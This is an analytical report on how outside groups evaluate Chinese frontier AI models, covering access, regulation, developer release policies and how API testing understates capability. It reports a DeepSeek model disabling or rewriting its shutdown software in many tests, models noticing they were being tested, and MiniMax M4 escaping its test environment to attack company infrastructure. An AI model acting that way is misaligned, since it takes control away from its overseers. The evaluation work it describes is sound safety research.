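A developer can also pay an outside group to test a model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared on 26 November. The report covers hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with its predecessor and with models from Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI), Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

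Although the developer was its client, Concordia AI had only black-box access to DeepSeek's model, through an API. It tested the model with and without additional guardrails. It found that the model was less capable than the best open and proprietary models in all five areas. The main concerns were some biology tasks and hacking, where the model could help a user find and exploit weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack alone.

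The contract did more to protect Concordia AI's independence than to secure access to the model. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results, and had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These protections are useful when the company being tested is also paying. Concordia AI designed the tests itself and checked the records for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. Such signs were common in some well-known tests of whether a model resists shutdown, so Concordia AI advised caution about those results. Published benchmarks have this weakness because they may have appeared in a model's training data.

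### Why Chinese groups don't get Western models early

The British and American institutes got early access to models by signing agreements with developers. No Chinese group is known to have a similar agreement with a Western developer, and three obstacles make one difficult to get.

The most basic obstacle is that China has no state institute whose job is to negotiate access to models. Singer and colleagues found that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) mainly represents China in international discussions. It was still doing so on 18 July 2026, when it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, with evaluation and standards on the agenda, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Such meetings can help testers in different countries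 agree on methods, but they don't provide access to models.

Chinese rules do little to create such an institute. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, does run safety evaluations. But if Chinese developers don't have to submit to regular testing, it is hard to see why American developers would offer their models to a Chinese body.

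American companies' own rules are a more direct obstacle. OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking traffic from places it does not support. Anthropic does not offer its models there either. In September 2025 it extended its ban to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other unsupported regions, even if they operate elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

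These rules make no general exception for safety researchers, though they were not aimed at them. Chinese groups still publish results for GPT and Claude models. Concordia AI, which says it tested through APIs, included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its November 2026 comparison. The results are evidence that these groups got access to the models somehow, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to it.

The third obstacle is distrust between the US and Chinese governments. CAISI and the NSA both test models for national security purposes. An American company that works with these agencies before a launch would find it awkward to give the same model to a government-backed laboratory in Shanghai at the same time. Companies may also worry about distillation (training another model on their model's outputs), which requires only the ability to send requests.

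There are small signs of other routes. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a group whose vice-chairs include officials from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. If that happened, Chinese authorities could rely on a British test of an American model without having the model themselves, provided they trusted the tester and were allowed to see the results.

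Europe may offer a more practical opening. In 2026 the European AI Office invited Concordia AI, a Chinese group, and 19 other organisations to a workshop on who should qualify as an outside evaluator of the riskiest general-purpose models. Concordia AI took part in the discussion, but the invitation did not make it an approved evaluator.

### What public access is good for

Testing public models lets a group compare many companies on one scale. The 13 models in the Shanghai laboratory's version 1.5 come from ten developers, and Concordia AI's platform covers 15 developers. CAISI had announced agreements with five developers by May 2026. Each new agreement takes negotiation, whereas a group that uses public models can add a company as soon as it releases a model.

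A research group can also publish what it finds. The companies in these reports did not have to approve the results, so the testers could name the models that did badly. Concordia AI could report that Grok's score on loss of control was rising sharply, and the Beijing institute could report that Llama was vulnerable to jailbreaks. CAISI, by contrast, no longer publishes its research.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published a report on 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had released on 17 October. The model was safer than earlier versions in several respects, but after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called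 the report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. Chinese groups had been publishing scores for domestic models since at least 2024, but usually as a few rows in a long comparison rather than as a whole report on one company's new model.

Other researchers can repeat much of this work. The Beijing institute published its benchmark, and the Shanghai laboratory offers a testing toolkit with more than 25 datasets. For version 1.0, the Shanghai laboratory also used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. A researcher in another country who doubts a score for Qwen or Llama can download the same weights and run the same test.

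Repeating a test is harder with proprietary models, because the provider may change its filters between tests or retire the model. Testers can reduce the problem by naming the exact version, as the Shanghai laboratory did with "GPT-5.2-2025-12-11", but they can't stop the provider from withdrawing it.

Groups that rely on downloads and public APIs are also limited to the models that companies release to the public. They can't test Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5, for example, or any model that a company uses only internally.

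## Does anyone outside the developer test Chinese models before release?

Outsiders examine some Chinese models before release, but seldom for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese state checks what a chatbot will say before its public launch. In August 2026, the developer Z.AI let selected partners test a model before it published the weights. MiniMax has since promised outside tests before it publishes the weights of its newest model.

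### The state's check on content

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC regulates the internet and sits directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. A model that fails the CAC's standards cannot legally launch. UK AISI and CAISI have no such power to stop a release.

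The CAC released a standard for this process in March 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It requires developers to filter their training data, follow set methods for labelling it and test their own models with questions. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates, and must update it at least once a month. The questions address 31 risks. Some of these match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, which include undermining national unity and endangering national security.

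One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write sample questions that test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's move to democracy as harmful to national unity. In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 recommended none and gave stock replies about the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

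These questions test what a model will say, which is a poor guide to what it can do. A model could answer all 2,000 acceptably and still be able to take over a company's network. The question bank is a form of red-teaming, but it covers the content of public services, not frontier risks. As Zhang Linghan noted, China requires no regular red-teaming for those risks.

The developer runs the test questions, and the CAC decides whether the model passes. Rejected applicants often get very little explanation, and the public mostly sees periodic lists of approvals. By April 2025, the registry listed 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms and was growing by 250–300 a month, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, about a paper by researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba. With that many filings, the CAC is unlikely to give each one the several weeks that UK AISI allowed for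 its most thorough tests.

A developer can also train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it, because the rules that China adopted in 2023 cover only generative AI available to the public and exclude research and development (Teng, 2023). Jeremy Daum, who writes the China Law Translate blog, thought these limits showed that regulators were giving more weight to innovation. It is less clear whether open-weight models must be filed, because the rules are vague about which services they cover. The researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba warned that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks.

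The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is backing a separate effort to build a safety benchmark. On 13 July 2026, a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard platform for checking compliance. The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight to check for false statements, leaks of private data and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

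None of those six areas is hacking or weapons. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's standard also has 31 risks, so the two lists may overlap heavily. In its notice, the centre asked for help building the benchmark, and the notice is not evidence that anyone has used the benchmark on an unreleased model.

### CAICT's voluntary tests

CAICT, the ministry's research institute, published its first safety results in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. The newsletter ChinAI compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that CAICT updated its benchmark the most regularly.

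In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu AI's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. These tests covered how safely the models handled coding. CAICT gave each model one of four ratings:

| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT was willing to rate leading Chinese models as high-risk, but it anonymised most of its results. Readers know which three companies made the 15 models, but mostly can't tell which model received which rating. The results are therefore of little use to a company choosing between Qwen and GLM for its programmers. Anonymity probably makes it easier to recruit companies, since a bad result harms them less.

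CAICT described other tests in a research report of November 2025. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it examined the full-size DeepSeek R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output.

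CAICT invited companies to register for its first testing round of 2026. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. The programme had grown to cover AI smartphones, development platforms and security tools as well as models. One new test measures how much of a coding job an AI system can do by itself, which is closer to a capability test than most of the others.

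There is no sign that any of these models was unreleased when tested. ChinAI's accounts of the 2025 results and the 2026 invitation do not mention unreleased models, and DeepSeek R1 had been public for months before the November report. A company could plausibly use registration to submit a model early, because it decides whether to take part and might want a certificate in time for a launch. But so far, CAICT's tests are better evidence of voluntary testing than of testing before release.

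### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. It said it delayed the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights before.

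GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and all of its gains came from further training. Z.AI wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. The card gives results for three hacking benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
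| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the American models at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into working attacks. Even so, its ExploitBench score had more than doubled within about two months, and Z.AI was about to let anyone download it.

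Z.AI gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, but the press reports and the model card do not name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partners were independent of Z.AI, whether they could examine the weights or only send requests, or whether they tested for anything besides hacking.

Accounts also differ on who else could use the model during those two weeks. Axios reported that only the partners had access. eWeek reported that only the sensitive features for exploiting flaws were reserved for partners. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written when the weights were still about two weeks from release, listed API prices and subscriptions from $18 a month. A framework that Z.AI later wrote with Concordia AI puts partner access first, then wider access and the API, and release of the weights last.

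Most likely, paying users had access before the weights came out, but to a version that refused some hacking requests. The partners may have started before the first paying users, but not long before if subscriptions were on sale around the time of the announcement. For GLM-5.3, then, testing "before release" mostly means testing before the weights were public.

Z.AI had delayed releasing weights before without citing safety. When it launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, subscribers got access at once, while the API, weights and technical report were due the following week, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026). Part of the wait for GLM-5.3 may therefore have been ordinary commercial practice, although the longer delay and the public explanation were new.

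When a developer offers a model through an API before releasing its weights, testers who aren't chosen partners can also test it in the meantime, because anyone with an account has access. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights were due.

Z.AI afterwards published a good deal about GLM-5.3's capabilities, including how well it finds security flaws, but almost nothing about how well its safeguards work. The model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks and long notes on how Z.AI ran them, down to the time limits and the websites the model could reach. It has no refusal rates, no results from the security partners and no account of what the company changed during the two weeks. Z.AI also opened a public ledger of 2,436 security flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects.

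Z.AI had added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security work, but they were bound to be weaker after 28 August. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once they had the weights. It argued that defenders needed open models too. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

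### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy requires one approval to offer a model through the company's website or API and another to publish its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, then puts it in one of three tiers.

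| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
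| L3 | At or above the level of the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

A model can be in different tiers for different risks, so one that is mediocre overall but excellent at biology still gets extra scrutiny. DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the filters it runs on its own servers, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. Those filters can change test results substantially. In Concordia AI's assessment, published about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

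Neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode mentions a requirement to test versions of a model that have been retrained to stop refusing requests. A model could therefore pass DeepSeek's tests because it refuses to help, then help readily once someone outside the company has retrained it.

The tiers also depend on what competitors have already released. If another company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one under its standard procedures, since attackers could use the other company's model anyway. But this also means one careless release by any developer loosens the requirements for DeepSeek's next model.

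None of the reported conditions requires an outside test. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. In the same article, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) questions whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, which provides some protection against pressure to launch.

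DeepSeek's future model cards must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the weights. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. Outsiders may therefore read that DeepSeek found a sufficient safety margin without learning how large it was. Concordia AI's assessment could have provided this kind of missing information, but it covered a model that was already public.

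### MiniMax's limits on M4

MiniMax announced its M4 model on the same day. According to MiniMax, M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models on most tasks. The company opened the API first and said it would publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. Paying customers therefore had access to M4 before the evaluations were finished. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, which summarises the company's launch page, does not identify the third parties.

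MiniMax also reduced some of M4's hacking abilities in the public version and kept a separate "Cyber" edition for approved security research institutions. In the company's own tests, which help explain these restrictions, M4 found and patched serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code and broke published encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. It also combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, and the company then strengthened its defences. These results come from *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

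According to Ma, MiniMax will offer the restricted abilities only to a small number of Chinese research institutions. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also reverses the usual situation, because a Chinese institution could access a version of M4 that UK AISI and CAISI can't. Testers who use the public API will measure a deliberately weakened model and may underestimate the full model's abilities.

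If MiniMax publishes the weights of the weakened version, how easily others could reverse the weakening depends on how the company did it. Someone with the weights could probably undo trained refusals. Leaving the relevant material out of the training data would be harder to reverse, but MiniMax could hardly have done that for the public version if both versions come from the same base model.

### What the open-weight framework asks for

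In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what a developer should do before releasing the weights of a model near the frontier. The framework is voluntary and leaves weaker open models to lighter rules.

It starts from the fact that a developer who publishes a model's weights is releasing many possible models, because others can modify the original. Developers should therefore estimate the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the weights, as well as how the model behaves as released. Ordinary users who can't retrain a model matter too, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result for anyone to download.

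To estimate the worst case, the developer attacks its own model by retraining it on harmful material, editing its weights or altering its internal signals, and then measures what the altered versions can do. Attacking the weights gives a better idea of the model's worst possible behaviour than tests that only send requests and read answers, which show a minimum. Tse and colleagues also want developers to check how well safeguards survive other common changes, such as compressing the model or merging it with another. They acknowledge that current safeguards usually fail.

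Auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal states, because an attacker will have the same access. Under the framework, the strictest requirements, including an outside audit, apply only to open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open models that only match them need standard tests and shared safety guidance. GLM-5.3 was behind the leading American models on two of the three hacking benchmarks, so the framework would not clearly have required an outside audit of it.

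The developer should also compare the model with existing open and closed tools. If people can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, publishing the weights adds little risk. DeepSeek's use of reference models is similar. Tse and colleagues also warn that several releases can each add a small, acceptable risk and together add a large one, so developers should periodically review the total. DeepSeek's tiers do not obviously address this problem.

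Finally, developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, later stages of training, design, tools or method of release. A developer that relied on its GLM-5.2 tests for GLM-5.3 because the two share a base model would have missed a large increase in hacking ability.

The results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish the weights of a green model with basic precautions. They should restrict access to a yellow model, for example by offering it only to vetted researchers or through an API while they continue evaluating the weights. They should suspend the release of a red model. Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the framework does not list loss of control as a risk, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

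Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release in practice. Z.AI is therefore citing its own conduct in guidance that it helped write, and the only reference for the example is the company's statement on X of 14 August. Z.AI made that statement two weeks before it published the weights, so it can support the plan but cannot show that the evaluations were finished. The public record of GLM-5.3 meets the framework's requests unevenly:

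| Before release, the framework asks for | Public record for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Tests of deliberately modified versions | No results |
| Audits with full access, for the most capable models | Unnamed partners had access in controlled settings; its extent is unknown |
| Comparison with existing models | Scores beside open and closed models, including on three hacking benchmarks |
| New tests after a material change | New capability scores; no new safety results |

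Z.AI may have done more than this. The framework recommends detailed model cards and evaluation data so that outsiders can check, but the company's release did not fully meet that recommendation.

### How much developers publish

Z.AI's silence about its safety results was normal for a Chinese developer. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

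| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result by the time of launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The percentages probably make the companies' leading models look worse than they are. The count starts in 2021, before most developers tested for dangerous capabilities, and gives every release the same weight. A company that publishes one flagship and ten small variants adds 11 models to the total, even if only the flagship needs a thorough evaluation. The count also ends before DeepSeek's policy and the launch of M4. Still, nine results by launch is very few for nine companies over more than five years.

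SemiAnalysis counted what companies disclosed, and it accepted that they could have tested models privately. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cited a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. DeepSeek did not publish the results or say when it did the work. Chang and Hsiao also wrote that pressure from Beijing's caution gives companies a reason to keep such information confidential. If they are right, a Chinese developer could test a model thoroughly, or let a state body test it, and have good reason not to disclose the testing.

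## How much can a tester learn through a public interface?

Anyone who pays for a public API can test the model behind it, but only with an ordinary customer's access. The provider's filters stay on, and the provider decides how much of the output to return. A test can still prove that the model can do a task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The tester may have written a poor prompt, provided too few tools or stopped the attempt too early. The model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. Most tests count all of these as failures, so a score is a lower bound on the model's ability at those tasks, which may be much higher.

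METR, an American organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the testing method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A made-up example shows how much refusals alone can matter. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks. The model refuses some and a filter blocks others, 40 in total, so the blocked share r is 0.40. The model completes 36 of the 60 tasks it attempts, so its success rate s on attempted tasks is 0.60.

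Measured score = (1 − r) × s = (1 − 0.40) × 0.60 = 0.36

The 36% figure understates this model's ability if it could also have done many of the blocked tasks. Its 60% success rate on the other tasks applies to all 100 only if the 40 blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest. The correct figure could be as low as 36%, if the blocked tasks were so hard that the model would have failed them all, or as high as 76%, if they were so easy that it would have completed them all. Filters target the most dangerous requests, which are often difficult too, so 60% is probably too high.

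The formula also works badly for long tasks, where a single block can end the whole attempt. If a filter had a 2% chance of stopping each step of a 32-step attack, and the steps were independent, it would interrupt about 48% of attempts. Only about 2% of requests would be blocked, so a tester who counted them would underestimate the filter's effect on the test.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones when refusals count as wrong answers. A model that scores 87% can't have refused more than 13% of the questions, but one that scores 20% might have refused up to 80%.

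### Three levels of access for outside testers

Better access helps a tester find out which explanation is right. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. The levels have the familiar names black-box, grey-box and white-box, but each also sets out how much the developer should disclose and how long the test should last.

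| Level | What the tester gets | What it makes possible | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Requests and answers before release, several checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the full written reasoning and filters that can be turned off; basic information; at least 20 working days | Finding obvious dangers and estimating how much the filters protect | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
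| 2: grey-box | All of level 1, plus retraining on the tester's own data, the probabilities of the model's next words and the filters' responses; more detail on settings and on the developer's own tests | More precise scores, and a better estimate of the most the model can do | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| 3: white-box | All of level 2, plus full access to the model's internal signals and to the filters, and free choice of the goal used in retraining; the developer's full test reports; more than 20 working days | Finding hidden abilities and behaviours that questions and answers miss | A step change in capability, when the decision to release depends on the result |

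Deeper access can let testers see a model's word probabilities, which reduces the number of requests they need. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only answers has to ask repeatedly, and even after 100 requests the estimate could easily be off by nine percentage points. With the probabilities, the tester can read the figure from a single request. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest deeper access to partly make up for a short testing period when a developer can't offer much time.

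They place testing through a public API below all three levels, in a category for testers with no access before release. The provider's safeguards can hide how capable the model is, and request limits can leave a tester with too few runs for a reliable result.

The levels are the group's proposal, based on published information and its own reading of the EU code of practice. The group thinks developers could achieve level 2 today. Level 3 is more speculative, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

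### What the Chinese testers could not see

For version 1.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's report, Liu and colleagues tested all five proprietary models through the vendors' APIs and kept within each provider's request limits. This access falls below the lowest level in Charnock and colleagues' standard.

The laboratory also used vendors' APIs for the DeepSeek models and the largest Llama model, although anyone could download their weights. These models were probably too big for the eight GPUs on which the laboratory ran most of the smaller open models.

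A tester who uses an API may not know whether the model or a filter blocked an answer. The model's full reasoning would help, because it often shows whether the model was unable or unwilling to do a task. But a provider may return only a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer.

Providers also restrict retraining. Some let customers train a model on their own data, as Microsoft's Azure service did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the provider can inspect the data and reject anything that looks harmful. That would include most of the data a tester needs to find a model's worst behaviour.

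The tester may also lose the account, because a long series of requests for attack code looks much the same to a provider's monitors whether it comes from a laboratory or a criminal. This is a bigger problem for a group in mainland China, since OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to restore an account there.

In version 1.5, Liu and colleagues used only open models for one experiment, on the AI agent social network Moltbook, because practical constraints kept them from using the leading closed models.

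### How the reports count refusals

In the Shanghai reports, a refusal can make a model look safer, less capable or both, depending on the test.

| Test | What the score measures | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, version 1.0 | The average of two error rates and two refusal rates | Raises the safety score |
| Laboratory procedures, version 1.0 | Error rates on two sets of questions | Counts as an error, which raises the safety score |
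| Capture the flag, version 1.0 | Share of challenges solved | Counts as a failure |
| Attacks by the model alone, version 1.5 | Weighted share of challenges solved within five attempts | Counts as a failure |

The biology score shows how much this can matter. In version 1.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 87.1% of one set of hazardous-knowledge questions correctly and 86.7% of a set on toxic proteins. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored almost as high, at 83.4% and 86.4%. But Claude refused 89.9% and 95.6% of the requests in two sets of harmful questions, while Qwen refused only 35.7% and 19.0%. The laboratory averages the four results, which gives Claude a safety score of about 53 out of 100 and Qwen about 21.

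The two models therefore have about the same knowledge, and almost all of the difference in their scores comes from how often they refuse to share it. The combined score is useful for someone deciding which model to offer the public, but much less useful for estimating what either model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The laboratory also publishes the separate figures, as Concordia AI does for its Risk Index, so readers can look at knowledge and refusals separately.

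Readers can't tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it refused or because it lacked the skill. Version 1.0 sorts failed capture-the-flag attempts into those that ran out of turns and those that used up their three guesses, with no category for refusals. Version 1.5 doesn't count refusals separately either, so it is hard to explain why xAI's Grok-4 scored only 0.012 on the test of autonomous attacks, solving only one challenge, from the 17 simplest. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, a much less prominent model with 36 billion parameters, scored 0.075.

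Grok-4 was probably better at hacking than its score suggests. It may have refused, a filter may have blocked it, or it may have worked badly with the laboratory's software. Each explanation has different implications for safety, and readers can't tell from the published score which is correct.

The best score on that test, 0.335 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, may be too high. The results table shows Claude and two other models solving one of the three challenges protected by a firewall, but according to the text, no model solved any of them. If the text is right, Claude's score should be about 0.27.

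### Testing with the filters off

Developers often give UK AISI and CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, so the institutes can measure the model's ability separately from the effect of its safeguards. In the made-up example, a tester could run the 100 tasks with the safeguards off, then repeat them with the safeguards on. If the model completed 60 the first time and 36 the second, the tester would know that it could do 60 of the tasks and that the safeguards had prevented 24. A tester with only the public API would get only the second result, 36.

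Turning off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access includes a version of the model without refusal training.

The institutes have also studied the filters themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them information such as how the safeguards were built, which weaknesses the companies already knew about and what scores the filters assigned. They also received several versions of "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on written rules about what a model may discuss. A customer sees only whether a request was blocked, while a tester with the scores can see that one wording came close to getting through and concentrate on similar ones.

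The institutes' access gives them too little time for testing. Anthropic gave UK AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the 20 working days in Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level. In that time, testers mostly have to reuse existing tests and can do little to adapt them or repeat the ones that fail. A customer of the public API can keep testing for months, as long as the provider keeps the model available and the account open.

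### How much the testing method changes the score

Refusals are only one cause of low scores. The cause with the best recent evidence is a limited computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger budgets than testers normally allow. They ran every task five times under each set of conditions, let the models submit repeated answers and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. A task counted as solved if any answer was right.

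| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: programming | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
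| HealthBench: medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A bigger budget doesn't always help. On the programming test the usual budget was already generous, and on the medical questions the models stopped improving early. The two large averages also cover models with widely different results, and the mathematics result is based on just 12 problems.

Hacking was among the subjects where results kept improving with more computing. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, so even this limit was too low to show the most they could do. On the 32-step practice network, three of five models were still improving at the limit. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was one of the two that levelled off, at a high score.

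Newer models generally gained more from the large budgets than older ones, especially on hard tasks. A tester who keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore tend to underestimate progress as well as ability.

Such testing is expensive for a paying customer. Running 71 challenges five times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could take up to 17.75 billion tokens for a single model, though attempts that succeed early use fewer.

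The Shanghai laboratory's version 1.0 set much tighter limits. Each model had one run at each capture-the-flag challenge, with at most 30 messages and three guesses. The laboratory set its warning line for hacking at a 40% success rate. DeepSeek's R1 came closest with 25%, and the best proprietary models reached 22.5%. For refusals alone to lower a model's score from 40% to 22.5%, the model would have had to refuse about 44% of the challenges, assuming those were of typical difficulty. The tight limits are at least as likely as refusals to have lowered the scores. Liu and colleagues put every model in the green zone for hacking, but added that they could not rule out that some had crossed the warning line.

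The biology result was closer to the laboratory's warning line, which for help with laboratory procedures was the average error rate of human experts, 41.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged about 45%, so an improvement of four percentage points would have taken it past the experts. Liu and colleagues acknowledged testing under "low-elicitation conditions" and thought the models might already have crossed the line with more effort to elicit their abilities.

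Letting a model reason before it answers can raise its score as much as extra tokens do. In the same report, Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the capture-the-flag challenges with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved only from 20% to 22.5%.

Reasoning also changed how often models refused. With reasoning on, Qwen's refusal rate on one set of harmful biology questions fell from 79.1% to 35.7%, while Claude's rose from 67.9% to 95.6% on another set. Because this one setting can change both r and s in the formula, a tester who reports only one mode may miss the more dangerous one.

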